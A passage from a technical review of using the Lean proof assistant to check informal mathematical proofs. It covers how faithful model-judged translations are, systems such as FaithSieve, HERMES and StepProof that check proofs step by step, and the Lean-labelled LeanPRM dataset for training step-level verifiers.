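The share of translations judged faithful also depends heavily on which model does the judging. *FormalScience* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini with a 7-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 pairs of verdicts. The correlation was only 0.28 to 0.37, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For the two strongest translators, in more than 95% of the disagreements GPT-4.1-mini accepted the translation and the smaller model rejected it.

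A judge's rejections also become less informative as translators improve. Suppose a share $e$ of the statements that compile is unfaithful, and the judge has false acceptance rate $a$ and false rejection rate $r$. The share of its rejections that are justified is

$$\frac{e(1-a)}{e(1-a) + (1-e)\,r}.$$

With both error rates at 10%, 79% of the rejections are justified if the translator gets 30% of its statements wrong. If the translator gets only 1% wrong, the figure falls to 8%.

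Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted about 83% of the statements from each and rejected 54 in all. Two other models reviewed those 54 and classed only 4 as translation errors. That count may be a little low, because one reviewer was Claude Opus 5.5, whose own translations were under review, and because the review had missed about one in six human-confirmed errors on earlier outputs. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one newer model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean proved the two equivalent. This inconsistency doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgment.

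For an evaluator building an anchor, these mistaken rejections mostly reduce coverage by discarding usable statements. Mistaken acceptances are worse because they attach a Lean verdict to the wrong claim.

### What Lean itself can show

Lean can sometimes expose an unfaithful statement without anyone reading the prose. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu et al., 2026) presents a review tool that searches for a counterexample to the statement, tries to prove that the hypotheses contradict each other (as $n < 3$ and $n > 5$ do), and removes each hypothesis in turn to see whether the theorem still holds. If it does, that suggests the hypothesis is superfluous or the conclusion is too weak.

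The team ran these checks on 1,527 statements that people had labelled, or that the team had constructed, as faithful or unfaithful. Counterexamples and contradictions flagged 47 statements, and only two of those flags conflicted with the label. Also flagging unneeded hypotheses raised the total to 85, with ten flags that conflicted with the label. Eight of those ten were on faithful statements with an unneeded hypothesis.

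The two disagreements in the stricter group are probably errors in the labels. Both concern a textbook exercise that the translator stated for all natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, where the claim is false, and the reference version excludes zero.

These checks caught only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements, because most unfaithful statements are true and consistent but make a different claim from the informal statement. All four theorems in the code at the start of this section would pass them.

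Che and colleagues also tested whether this evidence improves a model judge. On its own, the judge, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B, was right on 84.5% of the statements. Adding the results of the checks to its prompt gave 84.0%, and letting a counterexample or contradiction overrule it gave 84.7%. Overruling changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better. The checks added little because the judge already rejected most of the statements they could catch.

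About 60% of the statements were unfaithful, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored about 60%, compared with this judge's 84.5%. Most of the statements were translations of ordinary textbook exercises. Among the graduate-level statements, which came from Zhang and colleagues' audits, the judge flagged 78 as unfaithful, but only 40 of those were unfaithful according to the human scores.

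Lin and colleagues use a different kind of evidence for problems with a single answer. A faithful statement of such a problem should be provable for only one value. If Lean accepts proofs for two values, as with 3 and 6 in the candy problem, the translation must be wrong. They trained a prover to look for such pairs, and it flagged 225 statements, or 6.1% of those they examined. Without this evidence, two strong model judges both labeled 187 of the 225 unfaithful and 17 faithful. When shown that two answers had passed, both judges relabeled all 17 as unfaithful.

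The change of mind proves little, since the question largely revealed the expected reply. But the 17 cases show that two good judges can make the same mistake, and that Lean can catch some of these mistakes. Lin and colleagues caution that an unflagged statement may still be unfaithful, because a wrong translation can also have exactly one provable answer.

When Lean refutes the formal version of a textbook theorem, the translation is usually at fault, because the theorem is almost certainly true. A step in a model-written proof can't be presumed true, so if Lean refutes its formal version, the mistake may be in either the original step or the translation. Someone has to compare the two versions to find out which.

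A correct judgment of faithfulness can go out of date, because a definition that a theorem relies on can change while the theorem's text stays the same. ProofPatch therefore stores each reviewer's decision with a fingerprint of the statement and the definitions behind it. Che and colleagues tested this on 229 pairs of successive versions of Mathlib files, with 12,898 simulated review decisions. The tool returned 118 decisions for review, and comparing only the statements' text would have missed 78 of them. Anyone who keeps a calibration set for several years should at least record which versions of Lean and Mathlib the reviewers used.

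### Why reviewers disagree

Human reviewers are the usual reference for all of these methods, but they often disagree. On 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, pairs of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers agreed 70% to 75% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.12 and 0.27. These cases were hard because of how they were selected. On the random sample from Aristotle, pairs of reviewers agreed 76% to 91% of the time.

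Reviewers sometimes disagree because judging a translation can require knowing Lean's conventions. One example is the textbook statement that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation looks word-for-word, and one reviewer gave it 10 out of 10, while the others gave it 5 and 2. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the formal statement but doesn't contain the identity.

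Some disagreements between reviewers come from different ideas of what a formal statement has to spell out. One source statement says that a map between groups is an injective homomorphism. The translation states only injectivity, because in Mathlib the map's type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Two reviewers rejected this translation and one accepted it, although all three could presumably agree on what the Lean code means.

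The informal statement can also be faulty. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 statements as false in the textbook or missing context. A translator can render such a statement literally or repair it, and reviewers may reasonably prefer either.

Majority voting doesn't remove these problems. Lean showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One omitted the hypothesis $a \le b$, without which the statement is false.

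It may help to ask reviewers narrower questions. Annotators in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* make three separate judgments instead of giving one overall grade. They decide whether each formal statement matches its source sentence, whether every key claim in the source has a formal counterpart, and whether every symbol can be traced to the source, its context or the library. When two annotators disagree, their answers at least show whether the disagreement is about a mistranslation or an omission.

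### Is the anchor circular?

A model that judges faithfulness reads informal mathematics and decides whether something else agrees with it, which is very close to what a prose verifier does. The procedure therefore looks circular if we can't trust a prose verifier until we have compared it with Lean, and can't apply Lean's result to the prose until a model has approved the translation. Checking with a second model doesn't obviously help, because models tend to share errors. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, but they decline to count this as independent confirmation.

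The usual reply is that comparing two statements is easier than checking a proof. A statement is typically a few lines long, while a proof may run to several pages and fail at any step. An evaluator with 100 formal proofs of one theorem also has to compare the theorem's formal statement with the prose only once, which makes it practical to ask an expert. This advantage largely disappears when the evaluator wants to check individual steps, because every step of every proof then needs its own translation.

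The evidence that this comparison is easier than grading proofs is mixed. The 95.7% precision in *Beyond Compilation* shows that two strong judges together can produce a fairly clean set of statements from undergraduate textbooks. But experts often disagreed on the contested translations, and ProofPatch's judge did poorly on the graduate-level ones. The agreement figures also can't be compared directly with those for proof grading, because the olympiad graders mentioned earlier chose among eight marks, and reviewers with only two options will agree more often by chance. A proper test would give the same judges both tasks on the same problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong items, and none of these studies does that.

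Even if the comparison is no easier, the objection does not make the anchor worthless. Lean still checks the formal proof, so the remaining judgment is narrower than a verdict on the whole argument. Counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and pairs of provable answers also provide an outside check on a small part of that judgment. The objection does succeed against a pipeline whose only safeguard is a model's faithfulness score, such as the one in FaithSieve, when nobody has measured how often the score is wrong.

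Human review of a sample is the most direct way to measure how often formal statements make the same claim as the informal ones. In *Beyond Compilation*, an expert reviewed 70 accepted translations, which gave a 95% interval of 88.1% to 98.5% for the share that were faithful. At those rates, between 15 and 119 of every 1,000 statements accepted in the same way would make a different claim from the prose.

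## Checking an informal proof step by step with Lean

Lean can accept a theorem even if its prose proof contains a bad step, as the proof about odd squares showed. The code below formalizes two more examples, both short arguments about a real number $x$.

```lean
-- "x > 2, so x² > 5, so x² > 4."
theorem whole (x : ℝ) (ha : x > 2) : x ^ 2 > 4 := by
  nlinarith

-- "x > 2, so x > 1, so x² > 4."
theorem last_step (x : ℝ) (ha : x > 2) (hb : x > 1) : x ^ 2 > 4 := by
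  nlinarith
```

The claim that $x^2 > 5$ is false for $x = 2.1$, whose square is 4.41. The locality problem arises here because the theorem `whole` goes straight from $x > 2$ to $x^2 > 4$, so Lean never checks the false claim.

Formalizing each step separately exposes that error, because Lean would then need a proof that $x > 2$ implies $x^2 > 5$. It doesn't expose the error in the other argument, where every claim is true but $x^2 > 4$ doesn't follow from $x > 1$, as $x = 1.5$ shows. The theorem `last_step` has a proof only because $x > 2$ is still among its hypotheses. *ProofFlow* (2025) describes this shortcut in systems that let each step use everything before it, and uses a dependency graph to restrict each step to the earlier results that the prose relies on. Someone still has to decide which results those are. A generous reader would say that the writer still had $x > 2$ in mind,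 which would make the step valid.

Wang and colleagues designed FaithSieve to address the locality problem. It takes a numbered proof and returns either "correct" or the number of the first wrong step. Lean provides evidence about selected parts of the proof, and a language model makes most of the intermediate decisions.

### Finding the transitions worth checking

One numbered step of a prose proof often makes a substitution, derives a fact and moves to a new goal. FaithSieve first has a model split each step into substeps with one inference each, keeping a pointer back to the original step. The model must not correct wrong equations, supply missing hypotheses or change words such as "only" and "all", and a further check looks for changes that make the argument look better than it was. Two experts audited 50 of these decompositions and concluded that 43 preserved the first error. In the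 other seven, the error had been lost or altered before the later stages began looking for it.

The model then arranges the substeps as a tree of proof states. Each state lists the facts available at one point in the proof and the current goal, much like a Lean proof state but in ordinary language. Each edge of the tree is a transition from one state to the next. If a proof considers odd and even $m$ separately, the tree branches into one state that assumes $m$ is odd and another that assumes it is even. The olympiad proofs in the tests had about 16 transitions each. Every state inherits all the facts from the previous one, so the shortcut in `last_step` still seems possible.

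Checking every transition in Lean would take too many resources, so the model gives each one a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and FaithSieve treats transitions that score above 0.6 as suspicious. The threshold probably matters little, because more than 80% of the scores fall below 0.2 or above 0.8. FaithSieve focuses on the earliest suspicious transition, even if a later one has a higher score, and includes up to six transitions before it, because an early mistake may become obvious only when later lines build on it. Across 350 olympiad proofs, the search selected 31.5% of the transitions for closer checking.

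Lean doesn't check transitions outside this selection, so it misses any errors there. In a blind audit of 50 proofs, the search flagged only 65% of the transitions that a human reviewer had marked as faulty. But it covered the first error, which matters more for this task, in 23 of the 25 wrong proofs.

### From a transition to a Lean statement

FaithSieve turns each selected transition into one or more obligations, which are explicit claims that must hold if the transition is valid. The content of an obligation depends on the type of transition. These are five of the ten types.

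| Type | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Derived fact | The new fact follows from the facts already available |
| Goal reduction | Proving the new goal would be enough to prove the old one |
| Case split | The cases cover every possibility |
| Branch elimination | The case that the proof discards is impossible |
| Witness | The object that the proof names has the required property |

The types help prevent circular checks. When a step both introduces a fact and changes the goal, FaithSieve creates one obligation for the fact and another for the change of goal. With a single obligation, Lean might use the new fact as a premise before it had been established.

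One proof in Wang and colleagues' tests was for a problem that required finding the coefficients of a quadratic. It reached the equations $12a - 2b = 20$ and $9a + b = 14$ and concluded that $a = 4/3$. The obligation is to show that this value follows from the equations and the other facts known at that point.

Pure arithmetic claims, such as $1^2 + 2^2 = 7$, go to SymPy, a computer algebra library that can evaluate them directly. For everything else, a model writes a Lean statement and revises it until it compiles.

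### The faithfulness gate

A statement that compiles may still differ from the obligation in any of the ways described in the previous section, so FaithSieve scores it before trying to prove anything:

$$S_{\text{faith}} = \sqrt{S_{\text{prem}} \cdot S_{\text{conc}}}\; S_{\text{hol}}.$$

The premise fidelity, $S_{\text{prem}}$, measures how well the Lean hypotheses preserve the assumptions in the obligation and its context. A model lists these assumptions and grades how well each is preserved, from 0 if it is missing to 1 if it matches exactly, and FaithSieve averages the grades. The conclusion fidelity, $S_{\text{conc}}$, is the same average for the parts of the conclusion. The holistic score, $S_{\text{hol}}$, averages five other grades, which cover whether the statement concerns the same step, concerns the same objects, keeps the direction of the implication, keeps assumptions and conclusions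 in their roles, and makes a real mathematical claim.

Suppose an obligation has two assumptions and the Lean statement keeps only one, so that $S_{\text{prem}} = 0.5$. If the conclusion matches exactly and the holistic score is 0.9, the overall score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 1} \times 0.9 \approx 0.64$. A score of 0 for either the premises or the conclusion makes the overall score 0.

Averaging can hide a serious omission, though. If the statement omits one of ten assumptions and everything else is perfect, the score is about 0.95, even if the claim is false without that assumption. FaithSieve also requires the direction, the logical roles and the conclusion to pass individually, but it has no such requirement for premise fidelity.

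Adding an assumption to the Lean statement is more dangerous than omitting one. An omission makes the statement harder to prove, so a proof of it still supports the prose, and the main risk is a mistaken refutation. With an added assumption, the statement is easier to prove, and a proof may not support the prose. $S_{\text{prem}}$ averages over the assumptions in the prose, so an extra Lean hypothesis need not lower it, and detecting one depends largely on the holistic grades.

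If a statement fails the gate, the model's report on the differences goes back to the translator, which tries again until it runs out of attempts.

Two experts reviewed 135 statements without seeing the gate's verdicts and found 115 of them (85%) faithful. The gate had accepted 118, of which 105 (89%) were faithful, so it did only slightly better than accepting everything would have. It accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful statements (65%). With so few cases, the 95% interval for this false acceptance rate runs from about 43% to 82%, but even 43% is high for a safeguard. Of the 13, five added or strengthened an assumption, and six were vacuous or trivial.

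### A proof, a refutation or neither

Once a statement passes the gate, a model searches for a Lean proof. FaithSieve uses the earlier suspicion score to decide what the model should attempt. If the claim looks right, the model tries to prove it, and if it looks wrong, the model tries to prove its negation or find a counterexample. For the quadratic, FaithSieve chose the negation. Here is a simplified version.

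```lean
theorem not_four_thirds (a b : ℝ)
    (h₁ : 12 * a - 2 * b = 20) (h₂ : 9 * a + b = 14) : a ≠ 4 / 3 := by
  intro h
  linarith
```

Adding twice the second equation to the first gives $30a = 48$, so $a = 8/5$. The paper's commentary on this example mistakenly gives $30a = 24$ and $a = 4/5$. This error doesn't affect the Lean theorem, which is only that $a \neq 4/3$.

The search for a proof stops after ten minutes. FaithSieve records a timeout as inconclusive, as it does a statement that fails the gate, and counts neither as evidence that the step is wrong. Choosing in advance whether to prove or refute a claim saves time, but after a wrong guess the model may spend ten minutes trying to prove a false claim that it could have refuted quickly.

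Finally, FaithSieve maps the results back to the numbered steps. It marks a step incorrect if Lean has refuted a faithful version of an obligation, or if the formal diagnostics and the model's reading of the transition both indicate an error. It returns the earliest incorrect step as its answer. If there isn't one, the model reviews all the evidence and either accepts the proof or names a risky step.

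FaithSieve can return "correct" when Lean proved only a few local claims and a model accepted the rest, so its final verdict is not an anchor in the sense used so far. An evaluator who wants mechanical reference labels should keep only the obligations that Lean proved or refuted, and have someone check a sample of their translations into Lean.

### Results on 550 proofs

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory and on 200 university problems from six subjects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the proofs without being told to make mistakes. Mathematics PhD students marked the first wrong step, if any, in each proof and settled disagreements together. Exact accuracy is the share of proofs for which the verifier identifies that step or correctly labels the proof as valid. The table compares FaithSieve, running on GPT-5.4, with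 the same model judging each proof directly. The last row is calculated from the published error counts.

| | Olympiad, direct | Olympiad, FaithSieve | University, direct | University, FaithSieve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact accuracy | 72.29% | 81.43% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| False rejections | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
| False acceptances | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |
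| First error located | 133 of 197 | 146 of 197 | 42 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false rejections. On the olympiad set, FaithSieve gave 32 more exact answers than the direct judge, 19 of them on valid proofs. On the university set, it gave 19 more, 13 of them on valid proofs. FaithSieve was no better at catching wrong proofs. This pattern is probably because a small Lean proof can show that an odd-looking step is valid, while an error the model doesn't flag may never be checked in Lean.

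The direct judge was also a fairly weak baseline. Its prompt allowed only the verdict as a reply, and its 64-token output limit on the university set left little room for written reasoning. On that set, taking the most common of five direct verdicts raised exact accuracy to 76.0%, as did using two critics and an adjudicator. FaithSieve was still 8.5 percentage points more accurate (95% interval 2.5 to 14.5).

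FaithSieve was right on all 40 linear algebra proofs but on only 18 of the 30 in convex analysis. Neither set covers olympiad geometry or combinatorics, where the objects are harder to express in Lean.

### Which parts of the system help

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system and measured exact accuracy on the olympiad set again, using both GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open-weight model.

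| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full system | 81.43% | 74.00% |
| Tree of states only | 75.71% | 65.71% |
| Local transitions, but no Lean or SymPy | 73.43% | 71.14% |
| Direct judging | 72.29% | 53.71% |
| Faithfulness gate off or loosened | 70.86% | 70.86% |
| Whole steps instead of local transitions | 60.86% | 62.29% |

With GPT-5.4, removing either the gate or the local transitions left the system less accurate than direct judging. Adding Lean results without a strict gate also made it slightly less accurate than the version that used no formal evidence, which scored 73.43%. With Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller model, these two versions were about equally accurate. That model gained 20 points over direct judging, 17 of them from reading the proof in small pieces.

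These figures are hard to reconcile with the human audit, in which the gate accepted 13 of 20 unfaithful statements and rejected 10 faithful ones. A gate with that many errors seems unlikely to add more than ten points of accuracy. The test also loosened a separate threshold on the model's confidence in its translation, which may explain part of the drop. Where it could, the team reused saved intermediate results instead of rerunning the whole system. It seems safer to conclude that filtering helps than to rely on the size of the effect.

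In a test on 50 problems with GPT-5.4, FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as one direct judgment. Wang and colleagues therefore asked whether a prose verifier could do as well with a similar number of tokens. Using Qwen3.5-9B on 200 examples from BIG-Bench Mistake, an existing set of reasoning errors, FaithSieve reached 61.0% exact accuracy. A vote among 241 direct judgments used the same number of tokens and reached 51.0%. A procedure in which models challenged and defended each suspected error reached 55.5% with 83% of the tokens. Voting couldn't help much because the model often gave the same answer, and all 241 judgments agreed on 90 of the 200 examples.

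But those examples involve arithmetic, tracking objects and matching brackets, not mathematical proofs, and the model ran with its thinking mode off. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would match FaithSieve if it could use 125,000 tokens to think about a proof.

### What a failed check means in Safe, StepProof and HERMES

Three systems also check reasoning in small pieces. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) checks finished solutions to help choose the best of several. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) checks a proof sentence by sentence, using the proof assistant Isabelle instead of Lean. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lets a model call Lean while it is still solving a problem. The systems differ most in how they treat a step that the prover can't prove.

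| System | What it checks | What it tries to prove | If no proof turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithSieve | Selected transitions | The claim or its negation | Inconclusive |
| Safe | Each step that seems to need checking | The claim | Weak evidence against the solution |
| StepProof | Each sentence | The claim | Translate again, rewrite, or let the user assume it |
| HERMES | Steps that the model submits | The claim and its negation | Inconclusive |

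Safe never tries to refute a step, so its "not proved" label covers false claims, bad translations and true claims that the prover couldn't prove. Liu and colleagues accept this noise. They record one of four outcomes for each step (no check needed, no valid translation, proved, or not proved) and train a small neural network to predict whether the final answer is right from the sequence of outcomes alone, without the mathematics.

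The outcomes do carry some information. In a sample of solutions to competition problems, 56.7% of the proved steps came from solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved ones. The gap is modest partly because a step can follow correctly from an earlier mistake. The network alone picked a correct answer 55.1% of the time when choosing among five solutions by Llama 3.1 on MATH-500. The rate was 58.1% for an existing model that scores steps from the prose, and 60.0% for the two together.

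StepProof shows how misleading it would be to treat every failure as an error. Hu and colleagues ran it on the reference solutions to grade-school word problems, which are supposed to be correct. Only 6.1% passed completely with one attempt per step, and 27.9% with up to ten attempts at failed steps. Counting the rest as wrong would give a false rejection rate of about 72%. The translator was a small model with 8 billion parameters, so a current model would presumably do better, but some failures come from the way people write. A sentence such as "Make sure you see why this is the case" contains nothing to prove, and writers sometimes justify a fact only after using it. When Hu and colleagues removed such sentences and reordered others in 100 number theory solutions, the share that passed completely rose from 6% to 12%.

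StepProof, like *LeanSide*, lets users work through their own proofs interactively. If a step fails, they can set it aside and continue as if it were true, but the rest of the proof then depends on it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty of splitting prose into steps by generating each Lean step together with its explanation.

HERMES comes closest to FaithSieve in how it handles failure. It translates a submitted step into Lean and checks the translation by back-translation. It then searches for a proof and a refutation in parallel, so it doesn't have to guess whether the step is true. If it finds neither, the model solving the problem can continue with caution or try another approach. With HERMES, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 70% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, a US math competition, up from 50% on its own. The exam has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of six.

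Human reviewers examined 100 of HERMES's steps and judged 86% of the translations faithful on MATH-500 and 80% on the AIME. A mistranslation can affect later steps because HERMES stores proved steps and supplies them as hypotheses for later ones. If Lean proves a statement weaker than the prose claim, the next check may assume the full prose claim even though it was never proved.

The model also chooses which steps to submit. Its instructions are to verify every critical step, but it may not recognise a step as critical if it is wrongly confident that the step is correct. An evaluator using HERMES's checks to grade a finished solution would need to select the steps independently of the model.

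## Training a prose verifier on labels made by Lean

FaithSieve, Safe, StepProof and HERMES call a proof assistant every time they check a piece of reasoning. Another option is to use Lean once, to label a large set of proofs, and then train a prose verifier on the labels. The finished verifier reads only prose, so nobody has to translate the proofs it grades. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built a dataset called LeanPRM for this purpose and released it in October 2026. (A process reward model, or PRM, is a verifier that scores individual steps.)

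### From a theorem to labelled steps

The pipeline starts with about 17,800 theorems already stated in Lean, mostly competition problems. A model receives one statement and writes a numbered proof in a single reply. Each step has a sentence of prose and the Lean line that carries it out. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an earlier batch. The prompt requires the sentences to form a complete proof without the Lean code, and it forbids relying on one powerful tactic for most of the proof. Without that rule, the Lean code might skip the steps that Lean is supposed to check.

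In one of the published examples, shortened here, the theorem is that for every $k \ge 2$ and every bound $N$, some $n > N$ divides the sum of the $k$-th powers of its divisors.

| Step | Prose | Lean | Label |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix a bound $N$. | `intro N` | Correct |
| 2 | Try $n = 1$. | `use 1` | Correct |
| 3 | Show separately that $1 > N$ and that 1 divides the sum. | `constructor` | Correct |
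| 4 | Check that $1 > N$. | `exact absurd rfl (by decide)` | Incorrect |
| 5 | The only divisor of 1 is 1, so the sum is 1, which 1 divides. | `simp [Nat.divisors_one]` | Incorrect |

Lean reports its first error at step 4, so the pipeline marks the earlier steps as correct and marks step 4 and all later steps as incorrect.

The model writes the proof without access to Lean's output. With that output, it would fix its mistakes or give up, and the dataset would lack the wrong proofs a verifier needs for training. Inserting errors into correct proofs is an alternative, but Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, object that such errors look artificial. LeanPRM's prompt allows wrong attempts without requesting them.

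Even so, the errors aren't always natural. In the full text of step 4, the model writes that 1 need not exceed $N$ and describes this as "the weak point" of its construction. A verifier could learn to detect such admissions instead of checking the mathematics. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed incorrect proofs whose failing step contained phrases such as "invalid" or "does not follow", but they didn't remove this one.

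Step 5 is true, but the pipeline labels it incorrect because it comes after the failure. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use the same rule to reward a model that writes formal proofs. They argue that steps after an error can't be valid reasoning because they build on an invalid beginning. The rule does little harm when grading whole proofs, because one bad step invalidates a proof. The verifier's prompt also includes the rule, so "incorrect" on a step after the failure doesn't necessarily mean that the sentence is false.

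The first Lean error may come later than the first mathematical mistake. The attempt above goes wrong at step 2, where it picks a number that can't work for every $N$. Lean accepts that line because choosing a bad example is legal, and it reports an error only when the proof has to show that the example has the required property. A human grader might well mark step 2 as the first mistake.

### Separating bad mathematics from bad Lean

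Lean can also reject a step that is mathematically correct. One attempt to prove that $2^d - 1$ divides $2^n - 1$ whenever $d$ divides $n$ used the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$. The Lean code used the library theorem for this fact in a form that the installed version of Mathlib did not accept. Without a further check, this correct proof would have entered the dataset labeled as incorrect.

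A second model call therefore reads the statement, the steps and Lean's output. If the proof compiled, the model checks whether the prose and the Lean code have the same meaning. If it didn't, the model decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the syntax. It gets one attempt to fix a syntax fault without changing the argument, and the pipeline keeps the fix only if the proof then compiles. The model assigns every other failure to one of ten classes. Six are mathematical, such as a missing case or an unjustified assumption, and four are formal, such as a misapplied library theorem.

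Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then dropped every proof whose first failure was formal, because another model rated most of the steps that failed for formal reasons as sound. This removed about 36% of the incorrect proofs.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Theorem statements | About 17,800 |
| Proofs that received labels | 13,940 |
| Left after text filters and removal of duplicates | 13,007 |
| Left after removal of formal failures | 10,634 |

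The final dataset has 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs, with 152,005 step labels. No human annotator supplied any of them.

LeanPRM's "incorrect" labels depend on a model's judgment as well as on Lean. A Lean error doesn't refute a step, and FaithSieve and HERMES would treat it as inconclusive. LeanPRM labels the step incorrect if a model attributes the error to the mathematics. The labels on correct proofs are better supported, because Lean has accepted every line and the model only has to confirm that the prose matches the Lean code. A blind audit by another model also found these labels much more reliable.

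The checks on the Lean code are looser than those recommended for untrusted proofs. The prompt forbids `sorry`, but the pipeline doesn't screen the original proofs for it, and 605 of them contain `sorry`, its equivalent `admit`, or native evaluation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues searched the text of the correct proofs and found only one with an explicit placeholder, but they didn't check for indirect dependence on placeholders. In an incorrect proof, a placeholder before the first error could also cause an unproved step to be labeled "correct".

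The two main sources of theorems also have very different error rates. About 75% of the proofs of NuminaMath theorems are incorrect, compared with 6% for Lean-Workbook, whose problems look easier. A verifier could do well by learning to tell the sources apart. To prevent this, the team repeated examples until each source had equal numbers of correct and incorrect proofs. Lean-Workbook has 4,787 correct proofs and 284 incorrect ones, so each incorrect proof has to appear about 17 times.

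### The reward

The verifier reads a theorem and the numbered steps of its proof, reasons about them, labels each step, and gives an overall verdict. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning. For each proof, the verifier writes eight answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Let $R_c$ be the share of the correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and $R_i$ the share of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Let $V$ be 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The reward is

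$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,V,$$

where

$$R_{\text{step}} = \begin{cases} R_c R_i & \text{if the proof contains an error,} \\ 1 & \text{if it has no error and the verifier labels every step correct,} \\ 0 & \text{if it has no error and the verifier flags any step.} \end{cases}$$

The paper's example is a six-step proof in which steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 has $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 1/2$, so $R_{\text{step}} = 0.5$. Its overall verdict is right, and its total score is $0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65$.

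Multiplying the two shares keeps a verifier from scoring well by giving every step the same label. The table compares the scores different answers get on this proof with the scores they would get if the formula averaged $R_c$ and $R_i$ instead.

| Steps flagged | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | Reward with product | Reward with average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
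| Only step 6 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Steps 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Flagging everything would earn 0.65 with an average, without any reading, but with the product it earns only the 0.3 for the overall verdict, and nothing on a correct proof. Accepting everything still earns full marks on correct proofs, so only incorrect proofs push the verifier to find errors. An answer also earns zero if it breaks the required format or its verdict contradicts its step labels.

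The reward isn't very strict about where the verifier places the error. Suppose a 14-step proof, which is about the average length, goes wrong at step 2, and two verifiers each misplace the error by one step. One flags everything from step 3 onwards, catches 12 of the 13 incorrect steps and earns about 0.95. The other starts flagging at step 1 and earns 0.3.

### Comparison with human labels

For the main experiment, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one copy on LeanPRM and one on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset from 2023, using the same reward and 500 updates for each. They trained a third copy to solve competition problems, rewarding it for correct final answers.

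They tested all of these on LeanPRM-Bench, a set of 200 proofs held out from their dataset, and on four outside benchmarks. Hard2Verify contains responses to difficult open-ended problems, and IMO-GradingBench contains human-graded proofs for 30 olympiad-level problems. PRMBench and ProcessBench test whether a verifier can find the first error in a solution. The last column gives the range for four commercial models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1), which received the same instructions but no special training.

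| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained to solve | PRM800K | LeanPRM | Commercial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 71.7–80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 33.6 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0–86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7–85.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1–48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |

The rows use different metrics, so their scores aren't comparable. The LeanPRM-Bench score is the share of proofs in which the verifier labels every step correctly. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on correct proofs and the accuracy on incorrect ones, so guessing gives 50. The untrained model scores below 50 on Hard2Verify, presumably because answers in the wrong format count as errors. Some of the gain from either kind of training therefore comes from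 learning the format, and the gap between the two trained verifiers is more informative.

LeanPRM wins that comparison on four of the five benchmarks. I would put the most weight on IMO-GradingBench, where people graded the proofs and the gap is 9.4 points. The result on the in-house benchmark is harder to interpret. There the small verifier beats Claude Sonnet 5, the model that wrote most of the proofs, but on IMO-GradingBench it trails Sonnet by more than 14 points. The verifier has probably learned some of the pipeline's conventions.

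One such convention concerns unfinished proofs. A 19-step proof in LeanPRM-Bench ends with "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i" and never reaches its conclusion. The pipeline marks that last step incorrect, although a definition can hardly be false. All four commercial models accepted every step, which was an error because the proof is unfinished. But a person could reasonably object to the missing ending and still accept step 19.

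On ProcessBench, the verifier trained on human labels leads by 8.1 points. The benchmark's solutions are short and resemble those in PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also suspect that their labels are stricter about true steps with thin justification, but they haven't tested this directly. A longer run with 1,582 updates, most of them on earlier versions of the data, did better on IMO-GradingBench (71.8) and worse on ProcessBench (72.6).

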